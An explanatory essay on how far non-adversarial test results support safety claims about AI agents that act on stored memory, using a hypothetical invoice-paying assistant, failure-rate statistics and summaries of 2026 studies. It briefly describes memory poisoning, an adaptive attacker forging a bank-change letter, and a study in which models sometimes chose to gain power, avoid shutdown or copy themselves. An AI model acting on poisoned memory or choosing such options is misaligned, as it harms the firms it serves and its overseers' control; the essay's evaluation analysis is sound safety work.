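# What test results without adversarial inputs can and cannot establish about the safety of AI agents' actions

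## Agents that act on stored memory, and tests without an attacker

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. An agent can send an email that a chatbot would only draft, and it may also delete files or pay bills. Many agents also have a stored memory, made up of records they write in one session and retrieve in later ones, often without anyone reading them in between. Developers test these agents before release, and in many of those tests nobody is trying to make the agent fail. If an agent passes all of them, what do its developers know about the safety of its actions?

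In a hypothetical example, a firm uses an invoice assistant, an agent that reads incoming bills, keeps suppliers' account numbers in memory and makes the payments. The firm tests it on 1,000 invoices drawn at random from last year's files, using a copy of the payment system in which no money moves. The test mailbox also includes letters from a few suppliers saying that they changed banks during that year. All 1,000 payments go to the right account.

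The firm wants to conclude that the assistant is safe. Whether that conclusion is justified depends first on how such an agent uses its memory.

### From a stored record to an action

Surveys of agent memory divide the process differently. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a loop of writing, managing and reading, while *Learning to Remember* (2026) lists construction, management and retrieval, and adds evaluation and governance. For the safety of actions, it is enough to distinguish four steps, which are writing a memory, keeping it, retrieving it and acting on it.

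An agent writes to memory when it turns something it has read or done into a record. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) defines this operation as Write(m, M) → M′, where adding a unit m to the store M produces a new store M′. The definition does not require m to be true. The invoice assistant reads a supplier's letter and stores an account number. Ideally, it also stores the number's provenance, a record of who or what supplied it, when, and through which channel.

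A record can become wrong while the agent keeps it. The supplier may change banks, so a number that was right in March is wrong in June. The agent can also lose information when it condenses its own records. Du describes an agent with fifty interactions a day whose software repeatedly summarizes its history to save space. After a week, the history has been summarized at least three times, and a rare instruction, such as never to call the production database directly, may have dropped out. Du's numbers are illustrative, not measured, but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) points to real incidents, with no attacker involved, in which routine condensing removed a safety instruction and the agent then took destructive actions.

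When a task comes in, the agent searches the store and retrieves the records that seem to bear on it. The common method ranks records by their similarity to the query, and a record can be very similar and still wrong. Then the agent acts. Du writes the whole loop as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step t, the model π picks an action a based on the current input x, the records R it retrieves from memory M, and its goals g. The update U then produces the next memory from the old one, the input, the action, the environment's feedback o, and any reward signal r. Because each action depends on memory and affects what is stored next, one bad write can corrupt the memory for many later steps. If the invoice assistant pays the wrong account and nobody complains, it could later retrieve that payment as a record of a successful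 one.

Acting matters most of the four because many actions are final. A filter can stop a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, as Li and colleagues point out, but it cannot recall an email or a payment that has already gone out. The same record can therefore be good enough for one action and too weak for another. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shipping address stored sixty days ago with a recorded confidence of 0.72. An agent can reasonably send printed documents there without checking, but before shipping something valuable it should confirm the address, and decline if it cannot. In the paper, a record is critical for an action if replacing it with the true value would change the loss from carrying out that action. A supplier's account number is critical for a payment, but the name of the supplier's receptionist is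 not, even though the same search may well return both.

Wang and colleagues build this idea into a gate, a component outside the model that allows, checks or blocks an action before the agent carries it out. Their tests of the gate illustrate how the meaning of a safety figure depends on the kind of test that produced it.

### Three kinds of test

The simplest tests give the agent ordinary tasks and tools that respond correctly and on time. Most older agent benchmarks are like this. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares itself with six of them, of which five inject no faults and one does so partially.

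Other tests add random faults or outdated records. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) placed software between agents and their tools to delay responses or replace them with error messages, garbled values or nothing at all. They modelled the mix of faults on problem reports from 1,774 public code repositories. The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The faults represent everyday production problems, and they explicitly exclude intelligent attackers. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) varies the records instead of the tools. In one task, an agent has to book a room, and a calendar tool always holds the correct answer, Room B. Only the stored memory changes between conditions. It contains no record, a record of Room B, an outdated record of Room A, or records of both rooms.

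Outdated records alone can do serious harm. In *When Memory Lies* (2026), GPT-4o agents moved through a simulated world that had changed since they stored their memory of it. They died in 74.4% of runs when they trusted that memory, compared with 28.0% when they had no memory.

Tests with ordinary tasks and tests with random faults are both benign, meaning that nobody chose an input to make the agent fail. Benign tests can still be hard, as those death rates show.

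An adversarial test includes adversarial inputs, which are chosen by someone who wants the agent to do harm. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a successful attack as one in which untrusted content causes a harmful action that changes something outside the model. In memory poisoning, a false or hostile record gets into the agent's stored memory, and the agent acts on it later. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach a stated goal. The goal has to be stated because an attack can get a false account number into memory without getting money out of the bank.

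Published safety benchmarks test attacks more than robustness, meaning steady behaviour despite errors and small disturbances. Of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed, 13 hide malicious content in the agent's surroundings and 4 have the user ask for harm outright. Robustness was almost untested when their search ended in March 2026. Fault-injection studies like that of Iannillo and colleagues are newer, and readers could easily mistake their figures for security figures because the two look similar.

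### A false record, by chance and by design

A benign test most resembles an adversarial one when both contain the same kind of record. Wang and colleagues tested their gate on ten families of change. In the family called "misleading source trust", a record can keep a trust score of 0.95 even though the fact behind it has changed. An attacker would want a false record with a high trust score in the store. The test is still benign, because a script applied the change from a fixed list and nobody had first looked for the gate's weakest point.

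Suppose the invoice assistant's memory contains a false record. If a random error changed one digit of an account number, the firm may lose nothing, because the supplier may have no bill due or the bank may reject a payment to an account that doesn't exist. An attacker who has studied the assistant picks the supplier with the largest bill, gives the number of a real account he controls, words the notice like the assistant's trusted mail and sends it the week before payment. If he hears that the firm now checks new account numbers, he changes the plan. This is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence. The two false records may carry the same trust score, but the attacker's is more likely to lose the firm money because he has arranged the conditions that a random error would meet only by chance.

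Computer security calls these two situations Murphy's computer and Satan's computer. On Murphy's computer, which Schneier describes in the foreword to *Security Engineering*, a program has to work despite random errors and mistakes. Satan's computer, which Anderson and Needham describe in *Programming Satan's Computer*, gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Their paper is about the short exchanges of messages that computers use to identify users and authenticate transactions. Even an exchange of two to five messages was hard to secure against an opponent who could alter them at will, and people routinely found bugs in well-known exchanges years after publication.

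An experiment on hardware faults shows the same gap on a small scale. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that random bit errors changed how often models followed malicious instructions hidden in their data by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points. Yet among those errors the researchers could identify a single two-bit fault that made one model follow such instructions. That fault is only one of many in the average, but someone able to choose the fault would need only that one.

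### The parts of a safety claim

"The assistant is safe" is too vague for any test to support or refute. A complete claim specifies the system, the conditions, the harm and its rate, the level of confidence, and the attacker, if any.

Gu (2026) argues in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* that the score developers report for a model is the score of the model plus its harness, the surrounding software that manages memory, assembles the model's input, runs tools and checks actions. He cites work in which a redesigned interface substantially raised the same model's accuracy on a programming benchmark. If the firm moves its invoice assistant to a different memory store, the resulting system is, strictly speaking, untested.

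Test conditions should be compared with the operational profile, which is the mix of tasks and conditions that an agent meets in real use, with their frequencies. Test conditions can be realistic in kind and still differ from this profile in frequency. Iannillo and colleagues base their fault mix on the relative frequency of different faults in problem reports, but they note that it does not give the rate at which tools fail in operation. Their score of 3.23 was therefore obtained under stress and does not predict the score in ordinary use.

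Even planting a fault does not fully determine the test conditions, because the agent decides what to look up next. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,191 runs in which a tool had returned something false. In 44 of them, the agent relied on the falsehood and evidence against it appeared at some point. That evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected fact in 17 runs, and only afterwards in the other 27. Only the 17 can support a claim that agents disregard contrary evidence, since the other 27 show only that false information spread.

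The measured rate of harm can depend on which harms are counted. In the main test of Wang and colleagues, the gate let through no harmful action in 1,800 cases. Over all 1,920 episodes, 7.03% contained one, because this wider count includes episodes in which the agent had misread the user or proposed the wrong action. Wang and colleagues warn that treating the low rate as a general guarantee could lead to deployments without human oversight of irreversible actions. *SafeCommit* (2026), a study of a similar safeguard, likewise presents its controlled results as a check of the mechanism, not as evidence that deployed agents would show the same numbers.

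Rate and confidence belong together. A run of tests without a failure does not establish a rate of zero; it yields an upper bound on the failure rate, the highest rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence. For the invoice assistant, the claim that the firm can make looks roughly like this:

| Part of the claim | What the 1,000 test payments support |
|---|---|
| Which system | This model with this memory store, these tools and these checks |
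| In what conditions | Invoices like last year's, with genuine letters about changes of bank |
| Which harm | Payment to a wrong account; late or double payments are a separate matter |
| At what rate | No failures in 1,000, which leaves room for a true rate of up to about 0.3% |
| With what confidence | 95%, if the payments are a fair and independent sample |
| Against whom | Nobody |

More tests of the same kind would not settle the last row, because every letter in the test mailbox was genuine and believing it was always right. An assistant that confirms each change of bank by telephone and one that accepts whatever arrives would both have scored 1,000 out of 1,000. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a correct result does not show which evidence supported it or how memory shaped the decision. A single forged letter might distinguish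 the two assistants, but another 10,000 genuine invoices would only lower the 0.3%.

Filling that row requires other methods. A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. *Schneider on Security* advises builders to settle the threat model before they design any defence, because they may otherwise defend against the wrong attacker. Red-teaming is an organised search, by people or software, for inputs that make a system fail. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system, as described, has a stated property for every input the description allows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "verification" alone more broadly, for any assessment of whether a system works as specified.

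A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets one out for a coding agent, with claims, arguments connecting them, evidence at the end of each branch, and defeaters, which are reasons that would undermine a step if they were true. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classes both ordinary testing and red-teaming as empirical evidence, so one case can use results from both. In a safety case for the invoice assistant, the 1,000 payments would support a claim about how it handles genuine mail, and the possibility of a forged letter would be a defeater for any broader claim.

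## What a run of tests without harm says about the failure rate

The 0.3% in the invoice assistant's claim comes from a short calculation. Suppose that the assistant pays a wrong account with the same probability p each time, and that no test affects another. It then has a chance of 1 − p of getting one payment right, and of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting n right in a row. If p were 1%, a run of 1,000 correct payments would be a fluke of about one in 23,000, so the firm can rule that out. If p were 0.1%, the same run would turn up more than a third of the time. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run has a chance of exactly 5%:

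$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 tests the exact figure is 0.299%. The shortcut 3/n works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Doctors use it too. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advised surgeons to remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero or have not yet had a disaster in their own practice.

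The true failure rate may be far below the 0.3% bound, or even zero. But the firm makes 10,000 payments a month, so a rate of 0.3% would mean 30 misdirected payments a month. An assistant with that failure rate would pass the firm's test one time in twenty, and one that misdirected 10 payments a month would pass more than one time in three.

To rule out a failure rate one-tenth as high, the firm needs ten times as many invoices processed without harm. The last column below shows how long the firm would take to collect that many of its own invoices.

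| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failure | Time to collect the invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 9 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 3 months |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 25 years |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 25,000 years |

A single wrong payment among the 1,000 would raise the bound from 0.30% to 0.47%.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the 3/n rule is pessimistic, and that the pessimism builds up when people combine several such bounds. For example, if the firm bounded the rates of wrong accounts, wrong amounts, double payments and late payments at 0.3% each, adding them would give a total of 1.2%. But if none of the four happened in the same 1,000 tests, the firm can count any of them as the same kind of failure and bound the total at 0.3%.

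### When 1,000 tests count for fewer

The calculation assumes 1,000 independent tests. Suppose the firm had instead written 50 scenarios and run each 20 times. An assistant that handles a scenario correctly once will probably do so again, so later runs of that scenario add less information than the first. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ at 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, the 1,000 runs count as about 95 tests, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 3.1%.

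The 0.5 is an assumption, though measurements of agents make it a reasonable one. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which agents answered the same questions up to 64 times each, and separates the variation in scores due to the questions from the variation due to the agents' inconsistency. On GAIA, a set of questions that require tools and several steps of reasoning, the correlation between runs on the same question ranged from 0.304 to 0.774. Those values would put the firm's bound between 2.0% and 4.6%. However, they describe right and wrong answers, and harm may cluster differently. The firm cannot estimate its own correlation from a clean run, because all 1,000 results are the same. The cautious choice is to set ρ to 1, which counts the 50 scenarios as only 50 tests and gives a bound of 5.8%.

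A tester with a fixed budget should therefore run new scenarios before repeating old ones. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs, in which the variation between questions is five times the variation within them. Running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 questions forty times each. Testers who treat repeats as if they were new scenarios can be badly overconfident. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, cites work by Miller in which standard errors that allow for repeated sampling were more than three times as large as the usual ones.

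Even 1,000 different invoices may include few that could trigger the failure that matters. If only 100 of them came from suppliers whose stored account number was out of date, only those 100 tested how the assistant handles an outdated number, and the bound for such cases is 3.0%. The overall bound of 0.3% holds as long as these cases remain a tenth of the firm's business. If two large banks merged and half of all suppliers got new account numbers, the firm would make 5,000 such payments a month. The test doesn't rule out a 3% failure rate on these, which would mean about 150 wrong payments a month. This change in the operational profile would invalidate the 0.3% bound even though the assistant is the same.

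Choosing a version because it passed a test also makes the pass weaker evidence of a low failure rate. Suppose the firm tries 20 versions of the assistant, each on a fresh set of 1,000 invoices, and releases one that makes no errors. If every version had a true failure rate of 0.3%, each would have a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes would be 64%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against the similar practice of choosing the best run after looking at the results. The firm can avoid this problem by testing the chosen version again on invoices that were not used to choose it.

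### Harms that go uncounted

The test also has to detect each failure. In the firm's test, a script can compare account numbers with a list of correct ones, but many harms are harder to recognise. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a judge to check each task for violations of a list of rules. If a judge catches 80% of harms, a report of no harm bounds only the rate of harms the judge would catch. To bound the rate of all harms, the firm has to divide by 0.8, which raises the bound from 0.30% to 0.37%.

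This correction is small, but it assumes that the judge misses harms at random. If the judge never recognises payments that go to the right supplier for a fraudulent invoice, a report of no harm puts no bound on how often those payments occur. The 80% catch rate also needs evidence. Testers can plant known harms in the records and count how many the judge finds, but if it finds 80 out of 100, its true catch rate could still be about 71%, which would put the bound at 0.42%. Corrections also multiply. With 50 scenarios run 20 times each and an 80% judge, the bound is 3.9%, thirteen times the firm's original figure.

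An agent can also avoid harm by declining to act. Rabanser and colleagues define compliance as the share of tasks without a violation, so an assistant that refers every invoice to a clerk would score 100%. Suppose the invoice assistant paid 600 of the 1,000 invoices and referred the other 400. It had only 600 chances to pay a wrong account, so the bound per payment is 0.50%. A harm rate therefore means little without the share of tasks the agent completed.

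Counting failures also gives a misdirected payment of $40 the same weight as one of $4 million. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most agent failures do little damage while a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues account for severity in their safety score, which is 1 minus the product of the frequency of violations and their average severity. But an agent that commits violations of the highest severity (1.0) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits violations of the lowest severity (0.25) in 4% of tasks. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability average because an average would hide rare catastrophes.

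### Very low failure rates

Engineers met the limits of this kind of testing long before language models existed. A common requirement for an airliner's critical systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show why such a strict requirement is reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

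In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test such software. If the software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

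Removing errors one by one lowers the failure rate, but reaching a very low rate this way can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend using data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 to below 0.001 within six steps of debugging. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 errors before the program met the airliner standard, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The errors that cause frequent failures show up early, while each later one takes longer to find and its removal lowers the failure rate less. Littlewood and Strigini observed the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. They add that a repair can introduce a new error, possibly a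 worse one than it removes, and that only another long run without failures can give confidence that it hasn't.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that can run quickly in a test. A system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to process it could meet the same standard after about 16 months of testing. The invoice assistant seems to be a candidate, since it makes a payment only every few minutes and the firm can run many copies at once. If each test takes 30 seconds, 100 copies can complete 3 million tests in about ten days. However, 3 million genuine invoices are 25 years of the firm's business, and someone has to know the right answer to each. The firm could generate artificial invoices, but the bound would then apply only to the mix its generator produces.

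According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate the very highest levels of reliability.

### Evidence from before the test

It is natural to reply that nobody tests a system in complete ignorance of it. The firm may know that an earlier version worked well for a year, and it seems wasteful to ignore this. Bayesian statistics provides a way to count such knowledge. It starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini derive the chance that a system will run for a further time t without failing, after it has already run for t₀ without failing:

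$$R(t) = \left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a$$

The numbers a and b describe the prior. For an observer who knows nothing beforehand, the formula reduces to t₀/(t₀ + t), so 1,000 hours without failure give an even chance of another 1,000. By the same reasoning, the invoice assistant would have about one chance in eleven of getting through a month of 10,000 payments without a mistake. That estimate is probably too low for a system that competent people built, but 1,000 tests alone can't show that it is too low.

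When a equals 1, b acts like a number of clean tests that the observer credits to the system before testing begins. If an earlier version's record justifies a credit of 20,000 clean payments, the firm needs only 10,000 new clean tests, rather than 30,000, to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

The dispute is about how much credit is justified. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand. On the formula above, the credit has to supply the other 999,000 hours, so that person must almost believe the conclusion before testing starts. A good development record doesn't justify that much credit. If a method has produced eight successful products and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that the ninth will succeed is 90%. There is also no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software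 are, which is a serious gap for agents because their developers may replace the underlying model several times a year. Nobody knows how many of the old version's 20,000 payments still count as evidence after such a change. Prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed for a target of 1 in 10,000, but for a target of one in a billion it has to supply nearly all the support.

### Extrapolating to rare failures

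The tests discussed so far record only whether harm occurred. Language models allow a finer measurement, because they draw each piece of their output at random from a probability distribution. A harmless answer may have been luck, so researchers can try to estimate how likely it was.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that each of a few hundred or a thousand queries leads to a given bad behaviour, and keep the ten highest values. After a transformation, ψ = −log(−log p), the highest values tend to grow linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit a line to those ten values and extend it to estimate the probability for the worst query among, say, 100 times as many. When they used 900 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts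 were within a factor of ten of the true value.

One of their experiments involved no attacker. They wrote 100,000 different standing instructions that set a model up as an assistant in sales, medicine or some other field, and gave it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to gain power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They forecast how often an instruction would lead to the bad choice, using small samples in which none had. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the values.

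A factor of 11 is a large error for a payment system, but a run without harm alone gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. The forecasts depend on the line staying straight. Jones and colleagues checked that it does over at most three orders of magnitude, and only for later queries from the same source as the earlier ones. They also warn that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does in open-ended situations.

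Another approach is to make the rare event more common and then correct the estimate for that change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first show why this is necessary by putting 313 harmful requests, without any tricks, to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them, nearly all of which a tester who asked once would have missed.

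To avoid taking 10,000 samples every time, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily. They draw answers x₁ to x_k from this altered model q, and weight each by how likely it was under the original model p:

$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times likelier in the altered model than in the original counts as a thousandth of a harm. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method, called importance sampling, requires access to the model's weights, which a firm renting a model from a provider doesn't have. It also relies on a judge that can make mistakes, and the experiments covered only single answers, without tools or memory.

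The estimates depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to get around the safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rephrasing raised the probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A precise figure for one wording is therefore a poor predictor of the figure for another, which is another reason to test many scenarios rather than repeat the same ones many times.

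Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, reach much rarer events by training the altered model, step by step, to produce the event without drifting too far from the original. Plain sampling would need some 100 billion runs to measure a probability of one in a billion to within about 10%. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method was more than 800 times as efficient on average, even with training included. But most of these events were very simple, such as a small model producing a particular word fragment in a short text, because the researchers needed cases where they could check the answer. The search can also miss entire ways an event can come about, and the estimate then omits them without any sign that something is wrong.

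These methods are promising but hard to use for agents that act on stored memory. A wrong payment can result from a long chain of retrievals, tool calls and earlier writes, and someone would first have to define what counts as a wrong payment and then find all the main ways it could happen. The firm might still apply the basic idea by rerunning its most doubtful invoices many times to see which correct payments were nearly wrong.

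### What benign tests do establish

Benign tests give much stronger evidence for claims about things they can observe directly. One wrong payment proves that the assistant can make one, whether or not the sample was representative. The firm should check that the failure was real and not a mistake by the judge, but it should not dismiss a failure just because reruns don't reproduce it. If the assistant goes wrong on a certain invoice 1% of the time, there is an 82% chance that 20 reruns will all be clean. It would take about 300 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure again.

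Benign tests can also show that one version is better than another, if testers allow for chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on one benchmark. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes how one configuration's lead of 0.054 over another shrank to 0.0035 with repeated runs, with a confidence interval that included zero.

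Comparisons gain a lot when both versions work through the same tasks. Suppose an old and a new version of the assistant process the same 1,000 invoices. The invoices that both get right, or both get wrong, contain no information about which is better. Let n₁ be the number that only the new version gets right, and n₂ the number that only the old one does. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for agents, computes

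$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|n_1-n_2|-1)^2}{n_1+n_2}$$

and treats values above 3.84 as unlikely to be chance. With 12 against 2 the result is 5.8, and the firm can conclude that the new version is better on invoices of this kind. With 7 against 3 it is 0.9, which is no evidence of anything. And if neither version makes a mistake, the test cannot compare them, so the firm would need harder invoices.

This sort of measurement can also reveal slow progress. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over two years, on two benchmarks without attackers. They measured whether agents behaved consistently when repeating a task, coped with faults and rewordings, and could predict when they were likely to be wrong. Accuracy rose over the two years, but reliability by these measures improved only slightly.

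A benign test is the right way to find out whether a safeguard leaves ordinary work intact. A gate with no measured harm, like the one Wang, Wang and colleagues tested, might still be unusable if it stopped too many legitimate actions. Suppose the firm tests a gate on 1,000 genuine payments and it wrongly holds up 20. The rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2% to 3.1%, so staff would have to release between 120 and 310 payments a month by hand. These holds, unlike wrong payments, are frequent enough to measure with a sample of practical size, so the firm can decide whether the extra work is acceptable before it puts the gate into use.

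## How results change when memory ages, histories grow and tools differ

The invoice assistant's bound of 0.3% applies to one memory store, one set of tools and invoices like last year's. But suppliers change banks, the store fills up, and the firm eventually connects the assistant to new accounting software. Several studies from 2026 measured how such changes affect an agent's safety when nobody is attacking it. The one closest to the firm's situation tests AMV-Guard, the gate that Wang and colleagues built to check whether stored records are reliable enough for a particular action.

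### How AMV-Guard works

The gate runs only when the agent proposes an action that changes something, such as sending a message or switching a setting. It first lists the action's premises, the facts that must be true for the action to be right. For a payment, these would include the supplier's account number and the amount due. Some premises come from a language model and others from rules based on the tools' published descriptions. The gate connects these premises to the stored records they are based on.

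Next, the gate estimates how likely each record is to be wrong. It uses the record's age and source, the number of other records that support or contradict it, and the agent's own confidence. When Wang and colleagues had the gate rely on raw confidence alone, harmful actions got through in 65.83% of cases, almost as often as with no gate (66.67%). Fitting the estimate to a tenth of their training data reduced this to 3.40%, and fitting it to a quarter reduced it to zero.

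The gate can then check a record against the outside world, but checks cost time or money. A check is worth paying for only if its result could change what the agent does next. In the firm's case, suppose there is a 10% chance that a supplier's stored account number is out of date. Phoning the supplier costs $5 and gives the right answer 90% of the time. Handing the bill to a clerk costs $20, and a misdirected payment loses the full amount. If the supplier confirms the number, the chance that it is still wrong is

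$$p^+ = \frac{p(1-r)}{(1-p)r + p(1-r)} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1} \approx 1.2\%$$

where p is the chance of an error before the call and r is the reliability of the call. The best choice depends on the size of the bill:

| Bill | Expected cost of paying unchecked | Expected cost of phoning first | Cost of handing it to a clerk | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
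| $50 | $5 | $9.10 | $20 | Pay |
| $1,000 | $100 | $18.60 | $20 | Phone first |
| $5,000 | $500 | $25 | $20 | Clerk |

Even after the supplier confirms the number, a 1.2% chance of error on the $5,000 bill means an expected loss of $61. The firm would therefore still hand the bill to a clerk, and the $5 spent on the call would be wasted. Wang and colleagues prove that raising the stakes can change the decision on the same record from "proceed" to "check" to "decline". A check that was always right could remain worthwhile at any stakes.

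The full gate also sets a fixed limit on the expected loss and a fixed 5% limit on the estimated chance of harm. After every check, it updates its estimates and compares the options again. If no single check is worthwhile, it evaluates pairs of checks, since two together can settle a question that neither settles alone. On the development data, the gate approved only 17.0% of the safe actions without this step and all of them with it. When a check shows that a premise is almost certainly false, the agent receives the finding and can propose something else.

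### The zero in the main test

Wang and colleagues tested the gate in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with tools for sending messages and changing settings such as Wi-Fi. The agent first gathered and stored facts. A script then applied one of ten conditions without telling the agent, which had to act from memory. Some conditions changed nothing, or only an irrelevant fact. Others changed a fact that the action depended on, and some of those also made the available checks noisy, contradictory or impossible.

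The 1,800 cases without a harmful action are 600 test instances, each run with three random seeds. The gate approved an action in 44.17% of them, and in 31.83% the task ended without one after the agent received the check results. In the remaining 24.00% the gate declined. It also approved every safe action that the agent first proposed, so it did not reach zero harmful actions by blocking everything.

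The three seeds add little evidence because they vary only the simulated outcomes of the checks, and every rate reported for the gate was identical across them. The evidence is therefore closer to 600 cases than to 1,800. In about 400 of those 600, the action would have caused harm if the gate had let it through, and the rest were harmless. If those 400 cases were independent, the absence of failures would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.75% on the share of harmful actions that get through.

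The test instances are unlikely to be independent. The paper lists 80 for each kind of change, which suggests at most 80 underlying scenarios, each tested in several versions. If the gate always succeeded on every version of a scenario or failed on all of them, the bound would be about 3.7%.

The same list has test instances for only eight of the ten kinds of change. In the other two, two facts change at once. These occur only in messaging scenarios, and all their instances are in the training data. Wang and colleagues kept all versions of a scenario in the same part of the data, so if the test set had a messaging scenario, it should also have some of these instances. It therefore probably has no messaging scenarios, though the paper doesn't say so. If so, the zero comes entirely from changes of settings. A message to an outdated phone number would be much more like a payment to an outdated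 account.

Some of the harm outside the gate's score did not begin with a misread request or a wrong proposal. Harmful actions occurred in 45 of the 640 episodes (7.03%), but only 40 episodes began with such a mistake, so at least five of the harmful ones were among the 600 for which the gate scored zero. This is probably because the score covers only the agent's first proposal, and these harms followed a later one, made after the gate had sent the agent back to plan again. With two other models as the agent, the gate again scored zero, but end-to-end harm was 5.63% with one and 15.78% with the other.

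Finally, the result of zero harmful actions depends on how much is at stake. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the action and the memory fixed and changed only the size of the loss. At high stakes, the gate ran checks in 62.8% of cases and let no harm through. At medium stakes, it ran checks in 15.8% of cases, and 64.2% of cases ended in a harmful action. The gate is designed to let harm through whenever preventing it would be a greater loss than the harm itself, so its error rate can't be interpreted until someone decides how large a loss each harm is.

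### New tools and looser language

Wang and colleagues also tested how well the gate finds premises under less familiar conditions. They used 160 proposed actions for each condition and scored 158 of them. They then moved the gate to AppWorld, a simulated world of apps, where the agent worked on 100 tasks with both up-to-date and outdated memory. Nobody attacked the agent in any of these tests.

| Conditions | Harmful actions let through | Rate | 95% range |
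|---|---|---|---|
| Tools like those in training | 0 of 158 | 0% | up to 1.9% |
| Unseen kinds of tool | 13 of 158 | 8.23% | 4.9% to 13.6% |
| Unseen subject area and data format | 24 of 158 | 15.19% | 10.4% to 21.6% |
| Requests in unstructured language | 16 of 158 | 10.13% | 6.3% to 15.8% |
| AppWorld | 15 of 190 | 7.89% | 4.35% to 11.83% |

The ranges in the first four rows come from standard formulas, and the range in the last row comes from the paper. These rates include harmless cases in the denominator. Calculated the same way, the main test's upper bound is about 0.5%, so the rates on unfamiliar material are about 16 to 30 times that bound. The bound was correct for the main test's conditions, but a firm that relied on it after adding new tools would have greatly underestimated the rate.

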